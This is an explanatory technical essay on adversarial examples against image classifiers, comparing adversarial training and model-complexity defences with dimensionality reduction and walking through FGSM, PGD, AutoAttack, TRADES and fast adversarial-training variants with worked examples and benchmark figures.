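# Adversarial training and greater model complexity as defences against adversarial examples, compared with dimensionality reduction

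## What are adversarial examples, and why were the defences sorted into two families?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-known examples are photographs. A neural network (a program that learns to classify inputs by adjusting many numerical weights) correctly recognises a picture of a panda. An attacker then changes the pixels by amounts too small to see, and the network labels it a gibbon with near-total confidence. An attacker can also alter malicious software so that a detector passes it as harmless, or swap one word in a film review so that a program misjudges whether the reviewer liked the film.

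Researchers have tried for more than a decade to build networks that resist adversarial examples. Adversarial training shows the network such examples while it learns. Other defences add components to the network or make it larger. Dimensionality reduction compresses each input to fewer numbers before the network classifies it, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes. In 2016 a group led from Pennsylvania State University sorted the defences then known into two families, training on adversarial examples and raising the model's complexity. The group judged both inadequate and proposed dimensionality reduction as a better defence. Whether they were right depends largely on how one measures resistance to attack.

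In an early report, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the barely perceptible change to an image that would most increase a network's error, and found that it made the network misclassify the image. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data, so an attacker without access to the target may be able to find a change that works by using a substitute network.

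### How small is small?

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the usual formal definition. An input x′ is an adversarial example for a natural input x if the model misclassifies x′ and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is some measure of the distance between two inputs and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Many researchers also require that the model classified x correctly. The definition assumes that no change within the budget alters the true class.

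Distance usually means one of three norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value. Image files commonly store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows the attacker to change every pixel value by up to eight steps. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels if the rest stay the same. The ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed, which suits malware features that are either 0 or 1.

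Attack budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers per image. An attacker who changes every number by the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74. The usual ℓ2 budget on the same images is 0.5. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, keeps separate tracks for the two norms. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the listed models correctly classified an average of 76.36% of images under attack on the ℓ2 track and 53.44% on the ℓ∞ track. The attacker has less room to change the image on the ℓ2 track, so the higher average there does not show that those models are better built.

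Those percentages are robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when the inputs are unaltered. The most robust ℓ∞ model for CIFAR-10 in Bunzel's comparison had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, so the attack made it misclassify roughly one in five of the images it would otherwise get right.

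Any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack might succeed on an image where the tested one failed. Carlini and colleagues point out that computing the true worst case is usually intractable. They also concede that norm budgets capture only some of what attackers do. Someone who wants to fool a real camera may rotate an object or put a sticker on it, and a small pixel budget covers neither. Carlini and colleagues still defend the convention, arguing that a model that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones.

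### Many small changes add up

Why a change that nobody can see should matter so much is easiest to work out for a linear classifier, and this is the case that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products, and decides by whether the total, w·x, lies above or below a threshold. Suppose the attacker may change each input value by at most ε. The best plan for pushing the score up is to raise every input whose weight is positive by ε and lower every input whose weight is negative by ε. Each input then contributes ε times the size of its weight, and all the contributions push the same way. The score moves by

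ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

With n inputs and an average weight size of m, that comes to εmn.

Images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If every weight has size 0.01 and the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, changing one pixel moves the score by at most 0.001. Changing all 784 can move it by 0.784, which is enough to flip the decision on any image whose score lies within 0.784 of the threshold.

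Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.1 × 0.01 × √784 = 0.028. An attacker who chooses the signs can produce a shift 28 times as large. This is also why training on noisy images gives little protection against an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a deep network on digits with random noise added, and it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, against 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

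They also tested the linear case on real data, training a logistic regression model (a linear classifier that outputs a probability) to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original digits and 99% of the adversarial examples made with ε = 0.25.

The shift grows with n, but reducing the number of inputs through linear compression doesn't necessarily make it smaller. The attacker still edits the original 784 pixels, and a linear compression followed by a linear score is equivalent to a single linear score on those pixels, with its own weights. The compression helps only to the extent that it reduces the sum of those weights.

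### From one gradient step to a standard test

Deep networks are not linear, but an attacker can treat one as linear over a short distance. Training a network means lowering a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that measures how wrong the network with weights θ is about an input x whose true label is y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

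x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, the same kind of computation that training uses. For logistic regression, FGSM is exactly the optimal attack worked out above, but for deep networks it is a crude approximation. Even so, it made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits at ε = 0.25 and another misclassify 87.15% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 0.1.

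Goodfellow and colleagues took this success as evidence that deep networks fail because they are too linear. The success doesn't establish this, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test. Many common networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space and bend where regions meet, so one can count the regions on the straight line from an image to its FGSM version. The line crosses many of them, and FGSM directions tend to cross more than random directions do, which contradicts the assumption that the network behaves as a single linear function around the image. The linear argument does prove that linear models with many inputs are vulnerable, but it is at best a rough guide to why FGSM works on deep networks.

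The bends matter to the attacker as well, because a gradient computed at the starting point may be out of date by the end of a long step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. FGSM is the one-step case. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This matters because they define adversarial training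 as minimising the loss that the worst allowed change can cause, and they use PGD to approximate that change.

PGD can still fail for mundane reasons, two of which Croce and Hein (2020) identified in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. One is a badly chosen step size. The other is the usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network is so confident that the probability of the correct class is close to 1, the computed gradient rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying a network's raw output scores by a large constant can therefore make it look robust without changing any of its decisions. Croce and Hein showed the reverse on a published CIFAR-10 defence by dividing its outputs by a constant, after which PGD, which had been nearly useless against it, began to work.

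Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the model 5,000 times. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers and measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases. For 13 models the reduction was more than 10%. RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard evaluation, though Croce and Hein call it a minimal test.

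### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, its weights and how the defence works. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on another model and then uses it on the target. A defence that stops every white-box attack also stops transfer attacks, but the reverse does not hold. Carlini and colleagues therefore want defenders to test in the white-box setting. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except something small and replaceable, such as a key.

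An attacker's full knowledge of a defence matters little unless the attack uses it. Running old attacks at their default settings is a weak test of a new defence, because those attacks were tuned on earlier ones. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, after working out why existing attacks fail on it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the researchers who proposed them had already tried to evaluate them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that designing adaptive attacks can't be automated. A low AutoAttack score is therefore enough to reject a defence, but a defence with a high score still needs to be tested with adaptive attacks.

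### The sorting of 2016

In 2016, before AutoAttack and the guides to adaptive testing existed, Qinglong Wang, Wenbo Guo, Alexander Ororbia, Xinyu Xing, C. Lee Giles and colleagues, most of them at Pennsylvania State University, wrote three closely related papers on defences. *Using Non-invertible Data Transformations to Build Adversarial-Robust Neural Networks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2016) divided existing defences into those that augment the training set, mainly through adversarial training, and those that enhance model complexity. Its examples of the second category were defensive distillation, which trains a network on the output probabilities of another network, and stacking the classifier with an autoencoder (a network that reconstructs its input, here to filter out the attacker's changes). *Building Adversary-Resistant Deep Neural Networks without Security through Obscurity* (Wang,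 Guo and colleagues, 2016) and *Adversary Resistant Deep Neural Networks with an Application to Malware Detection* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), the latter first posted in October 2016 and revised for a conference the next year, give much the same account, often in the same words.

They object to adversarial training because there are infinitely many adversarial examples, so no training set can cover them all. They object to added complexity because an attacker who learns the design can train a copy of the whole system and use it to compute adversarial examples.

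The unlimited number of adversarial examples does not by itself rule out training a network to resist them. Ordinary photographs of pandas are also unlimited in number, and networks classify new ones well. Mądry and colleagues observe that if the loss is small even for the worst change allowed within a stated budget, then no allowed change fools the network, so training can focus on the worst change. Experiments are still needed to establish whether training can find that change and whether the result carries over to new images.

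Wang and colleagues' experiment is better evidence than their argument. In the paper on non-invertible transformations, they trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples. It misclassified 2.13% of clean digits and 25.06% of adversarial digits computed on an undefended network. When they computed new adversarial digits on the adversarially trained network itself, the error rose to 78.10%. This is a serious failure, though the network had been trained only against FGSM, a one-step attack.

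The copying argument assumes only Kerckhoffs' principle, and Wang and colleagues use it against both families in their paper on obscurity. They argue that existing defences work only while the training method stays secret. A distilled MNIST network correctly classified 87.06% of adversarial digits when the attacker computed them on an ordinary network, but 34.43% when the attacker's network was also distilled. For adversarial training, the figures were 89.09% and 33.94%.

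They call the harder of these settings "white-box", which can mislead. The attacker uses a substitute model trained by the same method as the target, not the target's own weights. Under the current definition this is a transfer attack, so even the lower figures may overstate how well the defences work. The high "white-box" scores that the paper reports for the group's own method may be overstated for the same reason.

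That method puts a transformation in front of the network. The transformation keeps most of the useful information in the input, but an attacker supposedly cannot invert it or pass gradients through it. In two of the papers, the transformation is a form of dimensionality reduction. In the malware paper, Wang and colleagues instead blank out randomly chosen input features, both in training and in use, without changing the number of dimensions.

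### Which family does dimensionality reduction belong to?

Two of the three papers link their own defences to the model complexity family, so the papers do not quite set two failed families against a third approach. In the obscurity paper, Wang and colleagues state that their transformation "follows the tactic of model complexity enhancement", and then argue that it goes further than earlier members of that family. The paper on non-invertible transformations makes the link less directly. It describes the complexity family as mainly combining data transformations with a standard network, which is also a fair description of the defence it proposes. Its review of related work also presents the group's effort as an attempt to improve robustness by enhancing complexity.

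Adversarial training is also classified inconsistently. The introduction to the obscurity paper describes both adversarial training and defensive distillation as increasing the complexity of the original network, but two sections later adversarial training is back under data augmentation. As the group used the word, "complexity" could cover every defence under discussion, including the one the group was recommending. The contrast between complexity and dimensionality reduction is a later simplification, though there is still good reason to treat dimensionality reduction separately, because it rests on the distinct assumption that fewer dimensions leave less room for an attack.

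Complexity has two meanings here. It can mean added components, such as an autoencoder, a random mask or an extra round of distillation. It can also mean capacity, which is how complicated a function the network can represent, and which researchers usually gauge by the network's number of weights, width or depth. Wang and colleagues begin their account of the complexity family with capacity, remarking that deep networks already approximate complex functions and have many parameters. They then attribute the networks' weakness to the simple path by which information flows forwards and backwards. The defences they list all complicate that path, and none is just a larger network of the ordinary kind.

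The two kinds of complexity can even move in opposite directions. According to the obscurity paper's introduction, the distilled and adversarially trained networks are more complex than the standard one, but they have far fewer weights. Based on the layer sizes listed in the paper, the standard MNIST network, with layers of 784, 500, 300 and 100 units, has about 572,000 weights, the distilled network about 168,000, and the adversarially trained one about 99,000.

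The wording matters because Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs significantly more "capacity", their term for size, to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. If so, the 2016 comparison probably put adversarial training at a disadvantage, since the network trained that way had less than a fifth of the standard network's weights. The group's own network was even smaller, with about 61,000 weights, but it received 200 numbers per image, while the others received 784.

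### What the sorting leaves out

Certified defences do not clearly belong to either family. They guarantee mathematically that no change up to a given size will alter the model's answer on a given input. Some do this by bounding the network's computations. Others use randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote, and their guarantee holds with high probability. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that certified defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when large changes were allowed. The two families also leave out detectors, which flag adversarial examples as suspicious rather than trying to classify them correctly, and can be used with any classifier.

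Later surveys group the defences differently. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) sorts defences for image classifiers into four groups: modifying the model, re-training it, pre-processing the input, and defending against patches, which are conspicuous stickers an attacker can print and attach to an object. Distillation and some detectors fall under model modification, and adversarial training under re-training. Pre-processing includes dimensionality reduction, image compression and ComDefend, a defence in which one network compresses the image and another reconstructs it. ComDefend closely resembles an autoencoder placed in front of a classifier, which the 2016 papers had classed under complexity.

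## How does adversarial training work?

In adversarial training, the training program attacks the current network at every step, then adjusts the weights using the altered inputs the attack produced. Wang and colleagues classed the method as data augmentation, which suggests adding a fixed set of adversarial examples to the training set. A fixed set would soon be outdated, because every change to the network's weights changes which alterations fool it. Versions of the method differ in how thoroughly they search for a damaging alteration and in how they balance altered inputs against the originals.

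### Mixing clean and adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues had already trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples, but they needed a slow optimisation to produce each adversarial one. The one-step FGSM attack removed that obstacle. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to train on a weighted average of the loss on the clean input and the loss on its FGSM version:

αL(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

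"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives clean and adversarial examples equal weight in training (α = 0.5), a first guess that worked well enough that no other values were tried. On MNIST, adversarial training cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Error on clean digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Enlarging the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and changing the rule for when to stop training lowered it further, to about 0.78%. Without adversarial training, the larger network had an error of 1.14% on clean digits, worse than the smaller network's 0.94%.

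A short calculation shows what the mixed loss does. Close to x, the loss is roughly linear, so the FGSM change raises it by about ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, just as it moves a linear classifier's score by ε‖w‖₁. The mixed loss is therefore approximately

L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)ε‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₁

This is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on how steeply it rises as the pixels change.

Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, reached the same connection from the other side. Ororbia and Giles also worked on the 2016 defence papers with Wang. Their method, DataGrad, starts from the penalty and asks how to train with it. The difficulty is that the penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the input, and training needs the derivative of that with respect to the weights. DataGrad estimates this second derivative as follows:

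1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
2. Turn it into a direction v. For a penalty on the sum of absolute values, v is the sign of the gradient, as in FGSM.
3. Move the input a small distance φ along v to get x̂ = x + φv.
4. Compute the weight gradient at x and at x̂, subtract the one from the other, and divide by φ.

If the penalty has weight λ, the update is the sum of the ordinary weight gradients at x and x̂, multiplied by 1 − λ/φ and λ/φ respectively. Setting λ = φ/2 gives Goodfellow and colleagues' equal mixture, and λ = φ gives training on adversarial examples alone. Each update takes two forward and two backward passes.

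The equivalence with a slope penalty holds only for small steps. A loss can be flat at x and rise sharply a short distance away, which a penalty on the slope at x does not prevent. Ororbia and colleagues searched values of φ from 0.005 to 0.1 on MNIST, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues trained with ε = 0.25. Wang and colleagues nonetheless used DataGrad as their formal description of adversarial training.

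### Training against the worst allowed change

Mądry and colleagues began from the guarantee they wanted. Let S be the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance all changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value. They look for weights that solve

min over θ of 𝔼₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where 𝔼 is the average over inputs and their labels. The inner maximisation is an attack on a fixed network. The outer minimisation is training. FGSM training fits this scheme as a version in which a one-step linear approximation replaces the inner search. Mądry and colleagues searched with PGD instead, and they dropped the clean loss from the objective.

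The training loop looks like this:

```
repeat for each pass through the training set:
    for each batch of inputs x with labels y:
        δ ← random values between −ε and ε
        repeat K times:                      # attack, weights fixed
            g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
            δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
            clip δ to [−ε, ε]
            clip x + δ to the valid pixel range
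        h ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
        θ ← θ − η · h                        # train, δ fixed
```

Here h is an average over the batch and η is the learning rate. The program discards each δ after one use. Mądry and colleagues ran 7 attack steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and they ran 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3 on MNIST. They used one random start per image in each pass, since the image gets a new start on the next pass.

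L is normally cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The attacker wants a wrong answer and uses the loss as a stand-in for that, but a higher loss doesn't always mean the answer is wrong. *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (Cevher, 2023), a lecture at the Swiss university EPFL, gives an example with four classes, where the correct one is "dog". One perturbation produces probabilities of 0.49 for dog and 0.51 for cat, which is a mistake with a loss of 0.71. Another produces 0.26 for dog and 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25 for the rest. The answer is still correct, but the loss is 1.35, so a search for the highest loss would select the perturbation that doesn't cause a mistake.

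BETA, the alternative in Cevher's lecture, attacks towards each wrong class separately and trains on the most successful adversarial example. With ten steps, its best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a self-adjusting version of PGD was 44.32%, compared with 44.36% for ordinary PGD training. Although the flaw in cross-entropy is real, correcting it did not improve peak robustness in this test.

### One training step by hand

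A logistic regression model with two inputs is small enough to work through completely, and FGSM finds its exact worst-case perturbation. In this example, the weights are w = (3, −2) with no bias term, the input x = (0.6, 0.5) has the correct label y = +1, and each component of x can change by at most ε = 0.2.

The score for the clean input is 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.8. This is positive, so the model classifies it correctly. The clean loss is ln(1 + e^−0.8) = 0.371.

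To lower the score, the attacker reduces the input with a positive weight and raises the one with a negative weight. The worst-case change is δ = (−0.2, +0.2), which gives an altered input of (0.4, 0.7).

The new score is 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.2, a drop of ε(|w₁| + |w₂|) = 0.2 × 5 = 1. The model is now wrong, and the adversarial loss is ln(1 + e^0.2) = 0.798.

The model gives the correct class a probability of 0.450 on the altered input. The weight gradient is −(1 − 0.450) × (0.4, 0.7) = (−0.220, −0.385). With a learning rate of 1, the updated weights are (3.220, −1.615).

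The clean score is now 1.124. The attacker can lower it by 0.2 × (3.220 + 1.615) = 0.967, which leaves 0.157, so the model withstands the attack on this input. Its adversarial loss has fallen to 0.618.

An ordinary training step on the clean input would have given weights of (3.186, −1.845). The clean score would rise to 0.989, but the sum of the weights' absolute values would also rise, to 5.031, so the attacker could move the score further and still push it just below zero. In this example, the adversarial step instead reduces how far the attacker can move the score.

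For logistic regression in general, the adversarial loss is

ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

Adversarial training resembles L1 weight decay, a common technique that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But Goodfellow and colleagues point out that in adversarial training ‖w‖₁ is inside the logarithm, so its effect fades once the model classifies an input with a comfortable margin, while weight decay continues to penalise the weights. They successfully trained MNIST networks against adversarial examples with ε = 0.25, but a weight decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck at more than 5% error on its training data.

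### Does the update reduce the worst-case loss?

The training loop treats δ as a constant when it computes the weight gradient, but the worst-case δ depends on the weights, so the update seems incomplete. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed this with FGSM. The sign function's derivative is zero or undefined everywhere, so training cannot account for how the attack will change when the weights change. The researchers tried smoother perturbations that allow for this change, but the results were weaker.

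Mądry and colleagues justify the shortcut with Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one input, max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y). If L is smooth enough in the weights and exactly one change δ* attains the maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

with δ* held constant on the right. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the reason is easy to see when δ* sits in a corner of the allowed box, as it does for logistic regression with no zero weights. A tiny adjustment to the weights leaves it in the same corner. Under an ℓ2 budget, δ* may slide along the surface of a sphere, but the loss at its maximum is flat along that surface, so sliding a little has no first-order effect. Ororbia and colleagues had argued that the omitted term would generally not be zero, because the attacker is up against the budget. Danskin's theorem shows that it is zero when the maximiser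 is exact and unique.

Real networks break these conditions. Common components such as the rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through, put kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues reply that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. PGD also finds only a local maximum, but they argue that the theorem can be applied to a smaller region where that maximum is the highest point, so the update at least makes progress against the adversarial example PGD found. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact attack, and instead cites the method's good results in practice.

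Ties between maximisers are a more serious problem. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that the gradient at any maximiser, provided it isn't zero, gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) proved this false. Cevher, who worked on that paper, gives a simple counterexample in his lecture. Let the loss be θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is a maximiser. If we choose δ = 1, the gradient is 1, so the update moves θ below zero. This raises |θ|, which was already at its minimum. The mistake in the original proof is to conclude that the loss must fall in one direction because it rises in the opposite one. At the bottom of a V, it rises in both. Logistic regression has such a V wherever a weight is exactly zero, because of the term ε|w|.

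Latorre and colleagues built a method that combines several maximisers to find a true direction of descent. On CIFAR-10 it was more stable than PGD training and gained robustness faster early on. PGD training still did better on networks with rectified linear units and batch normalisation (a standard step that rescales a layer's outputs), and the researchers say current theory cannot explain why. Mądry and colleagues had reported that the adversarial loss fell steadily throughout training. The case for the update is therefore mainly experimental, though Danskin's theorem gives a reason to try it.

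### TRADES: separating accuracy from stability

Mądry and colleagues' objective has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced one with a method called TRADES. They start by noting that an attacker can get a wrong answer on an input for either of two reasons. The model may already misclassify it, or the model may classify it correctly but have a decision boundary within distance ε. So

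robust error = natural error + boundary error

They illustrate the tension with inputs on a line from 0 to 1, divided into strips of width ε whose correct labels alternate. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has a natural error of 0%, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can move any input into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is the same because no attack can change its answer.

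Training by gradient needs smooth substitutes for both kinds of error. Take two classes, with a score f(x) whose sign gives the model's answer. The ordinary loss stands in for natural error. For boundary error, suppose x lies within ε of the boundary. Then some allowed x′ has a score of zero or the opposite sign, which means f(x)f(x′) ≤ 0. Now take a function ϕ that is never negative and is at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or below. One example is log₂(1 + e^−z), which equals 1 at z = 0. The boundary error cannot exceed the average of

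max over x′ of ϕ(f(x)f(x′)/λ)

for any positive λ. Zhang and colleagues prove that this term, plus a transformed version of the ordinary loss, bounds the gap between the model's robust error and the lowest natural error possible. To train with it, they drop the transformation, let λ set the balance, and extend the formula to many classes. Writing β for 1/λ, the loss becomes

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

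where f(x) is now the full list of class probabilities. The first part rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The part multiplied by β penalises any difference between the output on a clean input and the output on its altered version, and it never uses the label. The attack changes accordingly, since PGD now looks for the x′ whose output differs most from the clean output. At x itself this difference is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so Zhang and colleagues add a little random noise to get the attack started.

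With β near zero, TRADES is close to ordinary training. With a very large β, the cheapest solution is to give every input the same answer. Zhang and colleagues measured the range in between on CIFAR-10 with a small network and a 20-step PGD attack:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

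Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robustness by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robustness by another 6 points and reduced clean accuracy by 5. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point across the same range.

### A current recipe and what it costs

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe a full set of choices for CIFAR-10, which they took over from an earlier leader on RobustBench:

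- **Attack:** 10 PGD steps of 2/255 within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.
- **Loss:** TRADES with β = 5, and label smoothing of 0.1, which sets the training targets slightly short of full certainty.
- **Weight averaging:** a running average of the weights, with a decay of 0.995.
- **Optimiser:** stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005, and a learning rate that rises and then falls.
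- **Data:** synthetic images from a generative model.

The ten steps total 20/255, which is more than the 16/255 width of the allowed box, so the attack can recover from a bad starting value on any pixel.

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the model's weights during training. At each update, the copy becomes 99.5% of its old value plus 0.5% of the current weights, so it mostly reflects the last few hundred updates. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared PGD training with and without averaging on CIFAR-10. Averaging raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49% but lowered clean accuracy from 85.35% to 82.36%. It increased training time by about 1%.

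The method has changed little since. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses the same attack settings with TRADES and synthetic images. It adds a term that pulls the classifier's internal representation of each adversarial image towards the representation that a frozen image-generating model computes from a lightly noised copy of the original. This improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the finished classifier needs no extra computation to run.

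Training is where the expense lies. Bartoldson and colleagues count the work in one iteration in units of a single forward pass:

| Part of the iteration | Forward-pass equivalents |
|---|---|
| Output on the clean images, for the attack | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, each one pass forward and one back to the pixels | 20 |
| Outputs on clean and attacked images, for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass to the weights, for both sets of images | 4 |
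| Total | 27 |

An ordinary training iteration takes about 3 units of compute, 1 for the forward pass and about 2 for the backward pass. An adversarial iteration takes about 27 units, or nine times as much. The attack accounts for 21 of those units, so faster methods reduce the number of attack steps.

### Free and fast variants

A single backward pass can compute the gradients for both the weights and the pixels. Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses both gradients. It replays each batch several times, and every backward pass updates the weights and moves the perturbation one step further. The perturbation builds up over several steps, as in PGD, but the network changes between steps.

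Fast adversarial training returns to a single FGSM step. Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that starting this step from a random point within the budget can make the method work. A later variant, N-FGSM, draws the starting noise from a range wider than the budget. It also omits the usual clipping, according to *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026). GradAlign instead penalises the network when the loss gradient at one point differs from the gradient at a neighbouring point, which keeps a one-step attack accurate.

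Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty such methods in one codebase, with the same network, the same 100 passes through the data and no extra images. Some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs, are:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1,996 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 1,902 |
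| Free | 75.20% | 44.34% | 1,979 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 5,612 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 2,937 |
| PGD, weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 |

NuAT, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, comes within half a point of PGD in about 42% of the training time. Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, that holds against PGD without weight averaging, but none of their fast methods beats PGD with averaging, which is the fairer comparison because the fast methods all use averaging too.

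The FGSM row also overstates how well FGSM training works, because Pan and Yao keep whichever version of the network did best against PGD on held-out images during training. With plain FGSM training, the network at the end can be far worse than that version.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can run normally for many passes through the data before the network loses nearly all its resistance to PGD within a single pass. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. In a CIFAR-10 example from a table in Cevher's lecture, an FGSM-trained network's accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 42.64% but was 1.49% by the end of training. Its accuracy under FGSM was then 94.22%, so someone who tested only with FGSM would think the defence had succeeded.

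In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a network on examples from FGSM, a one-step attack. It correctly classified 87.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images, 90.9% of FGSM images and 0.0% of PGD images. It did better on FGSM images than on clean ones because FGSM uses the correct label to compute its changes, and the range of changes is so narrow that the network can learn to exploit them. They found FGSM training more reasonable for smaller perturbations, where the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar examples.

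The failure can happen because training only checks the loss at the point where the single step lands. The loss surface can change so that the gradient at the start leads somewhere harmless, while damaging changes remain elsewhere in the budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, a few training examples appear on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. Penalising the network for such examples prevented the collapse in the paper's experiments, with little extra computation.

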